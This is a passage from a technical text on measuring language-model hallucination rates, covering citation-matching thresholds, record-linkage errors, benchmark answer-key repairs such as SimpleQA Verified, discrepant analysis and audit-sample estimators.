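Title similarity is the percentage of distinct words across the two titles that appear in both. A score of at least 80 is a "confirmed" match, and a score from 65 to 79 is "probable". In the main results, everything below 80 counts as hallucinated, including the probable matches, although a language model with web search judged 71 of 75 sampled probable matches to be real.

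The score has two thresholds, like Fellegi and Sunter's method, but its weights don't depend on how common a name or title is. A few examples show what it tolerates, assuming that no word repeats within a title and that a wrong year gets no points.

| Citation of a real paper | Title | Authors | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the year is wrong | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| One of nine title words is wrong | 48 | 20 | 20 | 88 |
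| One of nine title words and the year are wrong | 48 | 20 | 0 | 68 |
| Five-word subtitle missing from a 12-word title | 35 | 20 | 20 | 75 |

The last two count as hallucinations in the main results. Long subtitles are a particular problem. If an index lists Naser's own paper under its full title, a citation with the right author and year but no subtitle would score about 59, which is too low even for a probable match.

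Papers that don't exist can also score high enough to be accepted. Suppose a real paper has a ten-word title ending in "II", and a model invents a "Part III" with the same authors and year. The two titles share 9 of the 11 different words they contain between them, so the invented paper scores 89.

Naser also calculated the hallucination rates with the threshold lowered from 80 to 65, so that probable matches counted as real.

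| Model | Rate at 80 | Rank | Rate at 65 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 1 | 9.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 2 | 17.8% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 3 | 14.0% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 4 | 11.8% | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 5 | 16.7% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 6 | 23.8% | 10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 7 | 18.1% | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 8 | 19.2% | 8 |
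| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 9 | 18.0% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 10 | 22.8% | 9 |

With the models' answers unchanged, the overall rate falls from 41.7 to 17.4 percent. Haiku 4.5's rate falls from 56.8 to 22.8 percent, and Maverick's from 33.5 to 11.8 percent.

The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.758, on a scale where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. Naser describes this as partial but significant preservation of the ranking, which is fair. Naser also writes that the top three and bottom two models stay the same, but in the table Maverick replaces GPT-5-nano in the top three and Kimi replaces Scout in the bottom two.

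Maverick moves up two places in the ranking and Scout three, although according to the text only Kimi and GPT-5-nano move by more than one. The text also attributes the shifts partly to Kimi having an unusually large share of probable matches and Mistral a relatively small one, but by the table's counts, probable matches make up 23 percent of Kimi's citations and 30 percent of Mistral's. Kimi falls in the ranking because it gains less than its neighbours from the lower threshold.

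Sampling error can't explain these reversals. At the threshold of 80, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 21.9 to 24.7 percent for GPT-5-nano and 32.4 to 34.5 percent for Maverick, so GPT-5-nano looks clearly better. But at 65, Maverick is ahead by 6 points.

Some of the study's conclusions hold at both thresholds. Haiku 4.5 has a higher rate than Haiku 3.5, and GPT-5-mini has a lower rate than GPT-4o-mini, although the gap between the GPT models shrinks from 33.9 to 7.4 points.

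The hallucination rate also depends on the prompt. When models had to recall papers themselves, the rate at the threshold of 80 was 74.1 percent for recent papers and 55.0 percent for influential ones. Both are above the overall rate of 41.7 percent, presumably because that figure also covers the easier task of choosing papers from a list. Naser suggests that the rate is higher for recent papers because models have read less about them. Matching errors might also contribute, since a recent paper may have a preprint and a journal version with different titles or years.

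### A real paper with the wrong year

A real paper cited with the wrong year may or may not count as a hallucination, depending on whether the test grades a reference as one claim or several. The paper exists, and a reader can probably find it from its title, but the year is false, which could matter to someone trying to establish who published a result first.

The combined score uses the year both to find the paper and to judge whether the citation is accurate, and a threshold of 80 doesn't work well for either. A citation with only the year wrong just passes, but one that is correct except for a missing subtitle can fail.

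A clearer method would be to identify the paper from its title and authors, have a person check doubtful cases, and then grade the year as a separate claim. The grader could also accept either the online or the print year.

This would give two rates, one for papers that don't exist and one for real papers with wrong details. Naser's results suggest that models differ in which error they make more often. For Maverick, 22 percent of citations were probable matches and 12 percent scored below 65. For GPT-5-nano, the figures were 5 and 18 percent. Maverick seems more likely to get the details of a real paper wrong, and GPT-5-nano to produce a citation that doesn't closely resemble any real paper.

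Of the citations the study counted as hallucinated, 58 percent were probable matches and only 6 percent scored below 30, which Naser classifies as outright fabrication. These fabrications make up about 2.5 percent of all 69,557 citations. Treating all the others as real would make the hallucination rate too low, because an invented title can easily share a few words with a real one.

### What mismatched records did to survey research

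Survey researchers have long faced a similar problem. To find out how accurately people answer questions about their savings or earnings, they link the answers to bank or government records and treat any difference as a response error. If they link an answer to the wrong record, an accurate answer seems wrong.

Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan analysed this effect in 1965. As Scheuren and Winkler describe their model, every survey answer has the same probability of a correct link and the same small probability of a link to each of the other records. The linked values then have the same average and variance as the true ones, so a simple check of the data won't reveal the problem. The differences between answers and records, however, become too large:

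variance of measured errors = variance of response errors + 2f × variance of true values

Here f is again the share of false matches. The formula assumes a large file and response errors that are unrelated to the true values. Suppose savings have a standard deviation of $1,000 and response errors have one of $100. With 2 percent false matches, the variance of the measured errors is 50,000, four-fifths of it from mismatched records, and their standard deviation is $224.

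False matches can also make rich people seem to understate their savings and poor people seem to overstate them, even if all the survey errors are random. When a record showing very high savings is linked to the wrong person, that person's survey answer will usually be closer to the average. In the model above, the apparent error falls by f dollars for every extra dollar in the record.

Economists call this pattern mean reversion and had often found it when comparing survey earnings with official records. Kapteyn and Ypma (2007), in *Measurement Error and Misclassification*, showed that the finding depended on assuming the official records were correct. Using Swedish data on the earnings of people aged 50 and over, they fitted a model that allowed for false matches as well as survey errors, and most of the mean reversion disappeared.

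To fit such a model, a researcher has to assume that some people reported their earnings without error. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2020), in *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings*, varied the assumed share of these people using British data and found that the estimates were somewhat sensitive to it. *Reconciling Reports* also uses British data, but fits a more general model that allows for errors in the official earnings figures as well as false matches. It too finds no mean reversion in the survey errors.

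A hallucination test could produce the same kind of false pattern. If a grader sometimes confuses towns with the same name, models will seem to understate the populations of large towns and overstate those of small ones. Models may also seem less accurate about people with common names because the grader opens the wrong records. An evaluator could check for this by repeating the analysis with only claims that have a reliable identifier.

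In a simple version of the 1965 model, if a fraction f of matches are false, the measured slope between two variables shrinks by a factor of 1 − f, so dividing by 1 − f corrects it. This assumes that a record is equally likely to match every wrong record, which Scheuren and Winkler don't believe is ever true. A false match usually resembles the right record. The wrong Mary Smith may well come from the same country as the right one, so a false match would often go unnoticed when the claim is about her nationality.

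Scheuren and Winkler suggest keeping the two best candidates for each record, with their match probabilities, instead of only the top one. A grader could do the same and check the claim against both. If the verdict is the same either way, the choice of record doesn't affect the hallucination rate, and people can concentrate on the claims where the verdicts differ.

### Measuring linkage errors

The match rate is the share of claims that link to a record. It doesn't measure how many of those links are correct. The ONS recommends also reporting precision, the share of links that are correct, and recall, the share of true matches that the program found. It describes four ways to measure linkage errors.

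The most direct way to check the links is to compare them with a set of known correct ones. Such a set rarely exists, so people usually review a sample of pairs with different match scores, looking for false matches among the linked pairs and missed matches among the unlinked ones.

Another way to find false matches is to look for impossible results, such as a hospital readmission after the patient's death. In a hallucination test, a program could flag any claim about a living scientist that was matched to the record of someone who died in 1850. This check takes little work but finds only the more obvious false matches.

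An analyst can also compare the characteristics of linked and unlinked records. If 80 percent of the population is over 18 but only 60 percent of the linked people are, the program has probably missed many adults or made false links to children. This comparison is harder to interpret for model claims, because invented people and papers should remain unlinked.

The last way is to change the linkage rule and see how the results change, as Naser did by lowering the threshold. This shows how much the rule matters, but not which version gives the most accurate results.

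Martinelli and colleagues used the direct method to audit links in GutBrainIE, a collection of biomedical abstracts about the gut and the brain. A program had linked 11,184 mentions of diseases, bacteria, drugs and other things to vocabulary entries. From a sample, experts estimated that 91.5 percent of the links were correct, give or take 4.7 percentage points.

Martinelli and colleagues sampled the links in clusters, grouping them by the wording and type of each mention rather than by the entry the program had chosen. Grouping by entry would have let the program's mistakes affect the sample meant to detect them.

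Estimated accuracy was 97.9 percent for bacteria and microbiomes, 88.3 percent for diseases and other findings, and 85.1 percent for chemicals and genes. The margins of error are about 9 to 11 points, so the differences between groups are uncertain. The interval for bacteria and microbiomes extends above 100 percent, which can happen with a Wald interval when the estimate is close to that limit.

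If a grader linked 8.5 percent of claims to unrelated records, a true hallucination rate of 2 percent would become a measured rate of about 10 percent. The increase would probably be smaller with links like these, because the reviewers also counted links to overly general entries as wrong. A claim about a specific type of diabetes might still get the right verdict from the general diabetes entry.

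### When correcting for false matches makes things worse

Scholtus, Shlomo and de Waal (2020), in *Correcting for linkage errors in contingency tables*, warn that correcting results for false matches can make the results worse, even if the analyst knows the exact rate of false matches.

The example has ten people and two yes-or-no variables, each from a different file. Each record has a 91 percent chance of being linked correctly, and here the program swaps two people's records. The table shows the number of people with each combination of answers.

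| Answers | True count | Linked data | Unbiased correction | Biased correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 4 | 3 | 2.87 | 3.12 |
| Yes, no | 3 | 4 | 4.13 | 3.88 |
| No, yes | 2 | 3 | 3.13 | 2.88 |
| No, no | 1 | 0 | −0.13 | 0.12 |

The unbiased correction moves every count further from the truth and makes one of them negative. In the first row, seven people answered yes to the first question and six to the second, so if the answers were unrelated, the expected count would be 7 × 6 / 10, or 4.2. False matches mix up the answers, so on average they pull the count towards 4.2. With these error rates, the average linked count is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4.2, or 4.02.

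The unbiased correction reverses this calculation and gives (3 − 0.1 × 4.2) / 0.9, or 2.87. But here the swap had lowered the count from 4 to 3, away from 4.2, and the correction lowered it further. If the linkage were repeated many times, the corrected counts would average 4, but any single one could be far off.

The biased correction moves the count towards 4.2 instead, giving 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4.2, or 3.12. It would be wrong on average, but Scholtus and colleagues found that it often has a smaller mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation. The best method depends on the table, particularly on whether the two answers occur together more or less often than they would by chance.

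A corrected hallucination rate can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a grader links 5 percent of claims to the wrong record and marks 9 of 200 claims, or 4.5 percent, as contradicted. With v = 0.01, solving the false-match formula for the hallucination rate gives (0.045 − 0.0495) / 0.95, or −0.5 percent. The result is negative because false matches alone should have produced about 10 contradictions, and by chance this sample had fewer.

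## Correcting the reference and rechecking disagreements

Evaluators can correct a reference's entries before grading, or recheck the answers that the grader marked wrong. Both methods help, but either can introduce bias if the evaluator relies on the models' answers to find errors in the reference.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, is a well-documented example. Its reference is an answer key that people compiled from web pages rather than a database, but it has many of the same kinds of error. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. As Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, one person wrote each question and its answer, and a second person answered it independently. The question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

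A third person then answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the set, and a grading program marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues examined all 56 and found that 15 were grading errors, 13 were the third person's mistakes, and 28 were due to real problems with the question or the answer key. They therefore estimated the dataset's error rate at about 3 percent. The most common problems were ambiguous questions, reputable sources that contradicted each other, and questions with more than one right answer.

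### Repairs and their side effects

When sources conflict, someone has to decide which to believe. History.com and Wikipedia, for instance, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A service record could show which is right. Choosing the date that appears on the most websites would favour the one copied most often, which isn't necessarily the most reliable.

An evaluator can fix a faulty entry or drop it. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did both when they cleaned samples from 15 older tests for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. If only the answer was wrong, they corrected it. For example, one arithmetic question mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key listed 2. They removed questions that made no sense, such as one that begins with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty.

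Dropping questions is quick, but it changes what the test covers. Sources probably conflict more often about obscure people and places, so a test without any conflicts will lean towards well-known ones, where models make fewer errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) suggests keeping unanswerable questions in a medical test and changing the right answer to "N/A". In a hallucination test, this would credit a model for declining to answer.

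For numbers, the evaluator has to choose a tolerance wide enough to accept true answers that differ from the reference because two sources round or count differently, but narrow enough to reject wrong guesses.

Other questions have several right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a correct answer can be marked wrong if the key lists only one of those years. The evaluator can list both years or reword the question. Vendrow and colleagues extended the lists of accepted answers in some reading tests but found it hard to list every possible answer to an open-ended question.

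Wei and colleagues tried to avoid outdated answers by asking only about facts that don't change. A question about a character's partner in a television series, for example, had to specify the season. This keeps a test usable for longer but excludes questions such as who holds an office now. An evaluator can include those by storing a date with each answer and putting the same date in the question.

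After repairing the reference, the evaluator should freeze it as a numbered version, because scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Freezing also preserves any remaining errors, and Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, points out that later tests often copy the frozen answers, errors included. A public list of corrections helps people who use these copies. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about documents, comes with the original file and a record of each change. It also documents about 95 unchanged answers that a capable model disagreed with but nobody could prove wrong.

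### How cleaning changed one model's score

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and Google Research cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and fixed many of the answers. They published the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step.

The score is an F1-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly, a, with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, b:

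F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9 percent of the final questions, so its F1-score is almost the same as its accuracy. A one-point rise in F1-score means that its measured error rate fell by about one point.

| Step | Questions left | F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
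| Respect publishers' limits on AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Reconcile sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Reconcile sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add ranges for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Much of the early work dealt with repetition. The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example.

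Haas and colleagues looked for conflicts by comparing the original source pages with answers from several models that could search the web. They removed non-numeric questions that were ambiguous or had more than one answer, and corrected other entries where they could. They removed numeric questions if the sources differed from the key by more than 5 percent. If removal alone caused Gemini's rise from 54.0 to 56.1, it had received credit for only about 31 of the 101 non-numeric questions they dropped.

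Adding ranges removed no questions but raised the score by 1.9 points, which means about 20 answers went from wrong to right. The 44 percent of numeric answers that were small counts or other exact values still needed an exact match. Numbers from 51 to 10,000 generally got a margin of about 1 percent, and larger ones about 5 percent.

Some of the answers accepted only because of the ranges are clearly right. The key listed an Indian chief justice's tenure as 1 year and 161 days, and a model answered 1 year and 162 days, which is correct if one counts both the first day and the last. Other cases are less clear. The key listed 8,282 UN Volunteers in 2019, and the new range of 8,199 to 8,365 includes a model's answer of 8,333, which could be a figure from another source or a near miss. Ranges therefore raise specificity but may lower sensitivity.

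The repairs raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points, from 54.0 to 58.4. Removing 73 easy questions then lowered it to 55.6, close to its 55.1 on the original set. Someone who saw only the original and final scores could conclude that the errors in SimpleQA hadn't mattered. Developers still use the cleaned set, which is among the factuality tests in *Thomson* (2026).

### Why hard questions have more wrong answers

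Test makers often favour questions that current models fail, so that future models have room to improve. But models can fail a question because it is hard or because the answer key is wrong. Keeping only the questions that models fail removes many with correct keys and few with wrong ones.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong, and every model fails those 30 questions and the same 40 percent of the other 970. If the test maker keeps only the 418 questions that all the models fail, the share of wrong keys rises from 3 to 7.2 percent. This share rises further as models improve, because they fail fewer of the questions with correct keys.

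| Correctly keyed questions that all models fail | Questions kept | Wrong keys among them |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 418 | 7.2% |
| 10% | 127 | 24% |
| 2% | 49 | 61% |

This calculation assumes that no model repeats a wrong value from the key. If one did, the grader would mark the answer right and the question would not count as a disagreement. The wrong key values among the disagreements therefore make models look worse than they are.

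It is safer to clean the reference before selecting hard questions. Haas and colleagues selected for difficulty both before and after cleaning. Before cleaning, when they chose among questions that shared a source page, resembled each other or belonged to an overrepresented group, they favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed. After cleaning, they dropped questions that all the leading models answered correctly.

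The later selection can't have raised the share of wrong keys much. Even if all 73 dropped questions had correct keys, a 2 percent share would have risen only to about 2.15 percent. The earlier selections may have had a larger effect. Reconciling sources removed 12 percent of the remaining questions, although Wei and colleagues had estimated an error rate of only 3 percent. Stricter criteria could also explain much of that difference, since a conflict between sources doesn't always mean the key is wrong.

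Choosing questions based on particular models' failures can also distort a comparison. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher. GPT-4o's failures helped determine which questions were chosen, so its lower score is expected. The two Claude models may have scored lower because they make some of the same mistakes as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

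Other hard tests also have many faulty entries. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a revision of Humanity's Last Exam. Its reviewers verified 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Models' accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong.

### Rechecking only the answers marked wrong

An evaluator can also recheck the answers that contradict the reference after grading. This takes much less work than checking everything, and it can change the results a great deal. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a program compared a system's answers with European heart guidelines and rejected 606 claims. On review, only 284 of them (47 percent) contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 were consistent with the guidelines, 50 were correct according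 to another source, and 37 followed a different edition. Many of the claims were repeats, and when each distinct claim was counted once, 59 of 160 (37 percent) were hallucinations.

The trouble is that such a review covers only the rejected claims. Suppose that a database contradicts 100 of a model's 1,000 answers and supports the other 900. People recheck the 100 and find that 40 are true, so the hallucination rate falls from 10 to 6 percent. But if 27 of the supported answers repeat errors in the database, the true rate is 8.7 percent. If the recheck itself is accurate,

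corrected rate = true rate − share of answers with shared errors

The corrected rate can equal the true rate but never exceed it. For the model in the earlier example that copied every error in its database, this recheck would leave the rate at 1.94 percent, although the true rate was 4.94 percent.

The 3 percent error rate for SimpleQA has the same weakness. Wei and colleagues investigated the 56 apparent disagreements but not the 944 answers that matched the key. If all three people read the same mistaken Wikipedia article, they would have agreed on a wrong answer, so the true error rate could be higher.

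Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, then use a better test to settle only the disagreements. Guidance from the FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, illustrates the problem with 220 hypothetical patients.

| Results of the two tests | Patients | New test is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 40 | 1 |
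| Both negative | 171 | 6 |
| Different | 9 | 1 |

Rechecking the nine disagreements showed that the new test was right in eight. The new test is right about 212 of the 220 patients, or 96.4 percent, but it appears to be right about 219, or 99.5 percent, because the recheck left out seven cases in which both tests gave the same wrong result. It misses 7 of the 51 patients who have the condition, so its true sensitivity is 86 percent, not the apparent 98 percent.

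Rechecking only the disagreements can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling them by flipping a coin would improve the apparent agreement.

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well. In the example with 1,000 answers, an evaluator might check 300 of the 900 supported answers and find that 9 are false. At that rate, about 27 of the 900 would be false, and the total rate would be 8.7 percent. The 95 percent interval, counting only sampling error, is roughly 7.4 to 11 percent.

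The sample helps only if the people checking it have better evidence than the database. The FDA likewise recommends using the best available method to establish the truth on at least some of the cases where the tests agree. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed modified versions of discrepant analysis that recheck some agreements, and concluded that researchers still need to establish whether these versions remove enough of the bias. The test used to settle the cases is often imperfect too.

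*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) audited VeriScore, a program that checks claims against web evidence. Two people labelled 300 claims without seeing the program's verdicts. On claims where the two people agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of its "supported" verdicts and 65 percent of its "unsupported" ones.

Suppose that VeriScore marks 200 of a model's 1,000 claims as unsupported, and that those percentages apply. Correcting the errors in only these 200 verdicts leaves 130 unsupported claims, or 13 percent. Correcting the errors in the other 800 adds 24 more and raises the rate to 15.4 percent. Errors are rare among the supported claims, but there are four times as many of these claims, so the errors still affect the rate. The two people judged whether web evidence supported each claim, so their audit would still miss an error that the web repeats.

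### Using models to find wrong labels

Language models can help people decide which reference entries to check. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, using 640 examples from four datasets in which people had labelled whether one text was factually consistent with another. Four models, each with four prompts, labelled the examples again. Where the models' combined label differed from the original, two experts judged the example without seeing either label, then discussed the examples they disagreed on.

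The experts' judgments implied that 6 to 21 percent of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95 percent confident in a different label, the original was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

Nahum and colleagues kept the original label whenever the models' combined verdict agreed with it, so the corrections could raise that verdict's score but not lower it. GPT-4, one of the four models behind the verdict, rose from third to first among nine, and its accuracy went from 73 to 83 percent. Much of that gain may be real, but errors that the models shared with the original labels remained hidden.

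DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from second place to eighth. It had probably learned some of the labelling errors and lost credit when the experts corrected them.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking tests. At least one of four models disagreed with the label on 40 percent of the examples. Three language-model judges then assessed whether the disputing model's reasoning was complete, coherent and justified. All three approved the reasoning for 344 examples, which went to human reviewers.

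Two people reviewed each of these examples, taking about four minutes on each. They initially agreed on only 52 percent and rechecked many of the rest. In the end they classed 117 as mislabelled, 159 as ambiguous and 68 as mistakes by the models. Unlike Nahum and colleagues' experts, they read the models' reasoning, so a persuasive but wrong explanation could have influenced them.

Seo and colleagues left the four models out of their later comparison because the models had been used to choose which labels to check, which could have given them an advantage. After the repairs, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, dropped from second to fifth of nine. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other 1,405 examples, which nobody inspected, may also be mislabelled or ambiguous.

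Such a search might miss many faulty items. Land used item response theory, a statistical method for analysing how test-takers answer individual questions, to find suspicious labels. Of the flagged items, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged ones. If a detector with those rates flagged 500 of 10,000 items, it would find 405 faulty ones and miss about 285.

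Estimating the overall error rate requires checking a random sample of the unflagged items. The corrections in MMLongBench-Doc-V2, for example, came from questions that one system answered confidently and got wrong according to the key, so they do not establish the error rate of the whole set.

### Checking a question with a database query

When the reference is a knowledge graph, a program can test each question and answer against it. After finding many faults in an audit of 16 question sets, Zhang and colleagues used this approach in KGQAGen, the method behind their own set. The program starts with an important topic, such as the Nobel Prize, and collects about 15 related entities from Wikidata. GPT-4.1 checks whether the facts connecting them are enough for a question that requires at least two steps of reasoning. If not, the model selects entities to explore, and the program adds more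 facts.

Once there is enough material, GPT-4.1 writes a question, an answer and a query in SPARQL, a language for searching knowledge graphs. The program runs the query on Wikidata and keeps the question if the result matches the answer. If it doesn't, a smaller model revises the query up to three times, and the program discards the question if the result still doesn't match. These checks reduced 15,451 questions to the 10,787 in the final set, which was about 96 percent accurate in the inspection described earlier.

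The query can expose an answer that the model invented or misread, but not a wrong value in Wikidata, because the answer and the query result both come from there. If Wikidata has the wrong birth year for a Nobel laureate, the answer and the query result will both give that year, and the question will pass the check. Likewise, if a record lists only three of a prize's four winners, both will omit the fourth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors and gaps in Wikidata limit the quality of the questions.

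A query can also give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a question asks who won a prize in 1990, but the query searches for a winner born in Oslo. If the 1990 winner is the only one from Oslo, the query will still return the expected answer. Revising a query until it returns that answer makes such accidental matches more likely, and a person has to read the question and the query together to notice them.

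The stored queries make it easier to keep the questions up to date, because an evaluator can run them on a newer copy of Wikidata to find the answers that have changed. Someone still has to check whether each change reflects a new event, a corrected error or a new mistake.

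## Correcting the measured rate with an audit sample

An evaluator can correct the measured hallucination rate without rechecking every claim by auditing a random sample. People check some of the claims the grader marked false and some it accepted, and the evaluator applies the error rate found in each group to the rest of that group. The checkers need better evidence than the database provides.

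In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 claims are false, and the test flags 484 claims, for a measured rate of 4.84 percent. The evaluator doesn't know that the true rate is 2 percent, so people thoroughly check a random sample of 1,000 claims. Suppose they find the following.

| Verdict of the test | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 944 | 945 |
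| Total | 21 | 979 | 1,000 |

### Two estimators

The misclassification estimator is the bias equation solved for the true rate. It is also called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen.

estimated rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this audit, the test flagged 20 of the 21 false claims, a sensitivity of 95.2 percent, and passed 944 of the 979 true ones, a specificity of 96.4 percent. The corrected estimate is (0.0484 + 0.9642 − 1) / (0.9524 + 0.9642 − 1), or 1.4 percent.

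The calibration estimator starts from the verdicts instead. It multiplies the size of each verdict group by the share of that group found false in the audit:

estimated rate = share flagged × share of these that are false + share not flagged × share of these that are false

Here that is 0.0484 × 20/55 + 0.9516 × 1/945, or 1.9 percent.

The two estimates differ because this audit happened to include 35 false alarms, when about 29 would be typical. As a result, the misclassification estimator overestimates the share of true claims that the test flags, at 3.6 percent, and subtracts too much. The calibration estimator takes the number of flagged claims from the full test and uses the audit only to estimate what share of them is false.

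Both estimators need checks on accepted claims as well as flagged ones. For *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), two annotators reviewed 500 confident errors that an automatic comparison had found in the answers of five models. They checked for false alarms, such as those caused by alternative names missing from Wikidata, and confirmed 98.6 percent as hallucinations. The audit left out accepted answers, so it can't correct a hallucination rate on its own.

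### Which estimator is more accurate

Kloos and colleagues compared these estimators with three alternatives: the uncorrected count, the hand-checked sample alone, and a method that estimates the bias and subtracts it. The table gives the root mean squared error (the typical size of an estimate's error) in percentage points for two cases, each with 1,000 hand checks.

| Method | Poor program, balanced groups | Good program, one rare group |
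|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected count | 5.0 | 2.82 |
| Subtract the estimated bias | 3.8 | 0.63 |
| Misclassification estimator | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| Hand-checked sample only | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| Calibration estimator | 1.5 | 0.36 |

The first case is the earlier example with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.6, where the uncorrected count is almost always 5 points too high. The misclassification estimator removes nearly all of this bias, but its estimates vary so much between audits that its typical error is also 5 points.

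The variation comes from the division at the end of the formula. With 1,000 checks, chance errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity add about 1.5 points of uncertainty. The formula then divides by 0.7 + 0.6 − 1, or 0.3, which turns 1.5 points into 5. If the program were no better than guessing, the divisor would be zero. The calibration estimator doesn't divide by this number, so a poor program can't inflate its error in the same way.

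Subtracting the estimated bias works less well because the bias depends on the true rate, which the evaluator doesn't know. The estimate uses the measured rate instead, so subtracting it leaves part of the bias (3.5 of the 5 points in the first case).

The second case is closer to a hallucination test. If the larger group, with 98 percent of the objects, represents true claims, the hallucination rate is 2 percent, and the test has a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.97. The divisor is now 0.91, so the misclassification estimator does much better than the uncorrected count. It still does worse than using only the hand-checked claims.

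The calibration estimator does better than the hand-checked sample in both cases, though not always by much. In the first case, using the poor program's labels improves the estimate about as much as 100 extra hand checks would. In the second, using the test's verdicts improves it about as much as 520 extra hand checks would.

Kloos and colleagues proved that, with a large enough random audit, the calibration estimator always has a smaller mean squared error than the misclassification estimator, unless the program is perfect. The misclassification estimator can also give impossible results, such as a rate below zero. Sometimes neither estimator is the best choice. If the false alarms and misses happen to cancel out, the uncorrected count is hard to improve on, and if the audit is small and the program is very poor, the hand-checked sample alone is better.

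### Correcting a published citation rate

The citation study *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* includes an audit that makes this correction possible, although Naser didn't use it that way. GPT-4.1-mini, with web search, checked 75 random citations from each of three groups: confirmed matches, probable matches and those scoring below 65. Its task was to search for the exact title and authors, then classify each citation as real, plausible but unverifiable, or fabricated. The last column of the table shows the audit results extrapolated to each whole group.

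| Group | Citations | Checked | Not confirmed as real | Estimated false citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40,529 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Probable | 16,939 | 75 | 4 | 903 |
| Below 65 | 12,089 | 75 | 67 | 10,800 |
| All | 69,557 | 225 | 71 | 11,703 |

The calibration estimate is

(16,939 × 4/75 + 12,089 × 67/75) / 69,557 = 16.8 percent

The published rate is 41.7 percent because it counts all probable matches as hallucinated. Of the 24.9-point difference, 23.1 points come from probable matches that seem to be real, and 1.9 points come from real citations that scored below 65.

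The standard error is the square root of the sum of W² × p(1 − p)/75 over the three groups, where W is a group's share of all citations and p is the share found false. It comes to 0.9 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 15.1 to 18.6 percent.

That interval is too narrow because the formula treats the estimate of zero false citations in the confirmed group as certain. If 4 percent of the confirmed citations were false, a random sample of 75 would contain no false ones about one time in 20. Four percent of the group is about 1,600 citations, which would add 2.3 points to the overall rate.

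The calculation needs the group sizes because the audit sampled the smallest group as heavily as the largest. Dividing the 71 false citations by the 225 checked would ignore those sizes and give 32 percent. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* describes a similar problem. In that study, experts checked 100 claims from a population of 300 to estimate how many errors a program had missed. The 100 included all 11 disputed claims in the population, so treating them as a simple random sample would have overstated the miss rate about threefold.

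Ignoring the group sizes distorts the misclassification estimator even more. The audit found 154 real citations, of which 75 were confirmed matches, so the specificity seems to be 49 percent. With a sensitivity of 100 percent, the formula gives a hallucination rate of −20 percent. Weighting the groups correctly raises the specificity to 70 percent, and the estimate becomes 16.8 percent, the same as with the calibration estimator.

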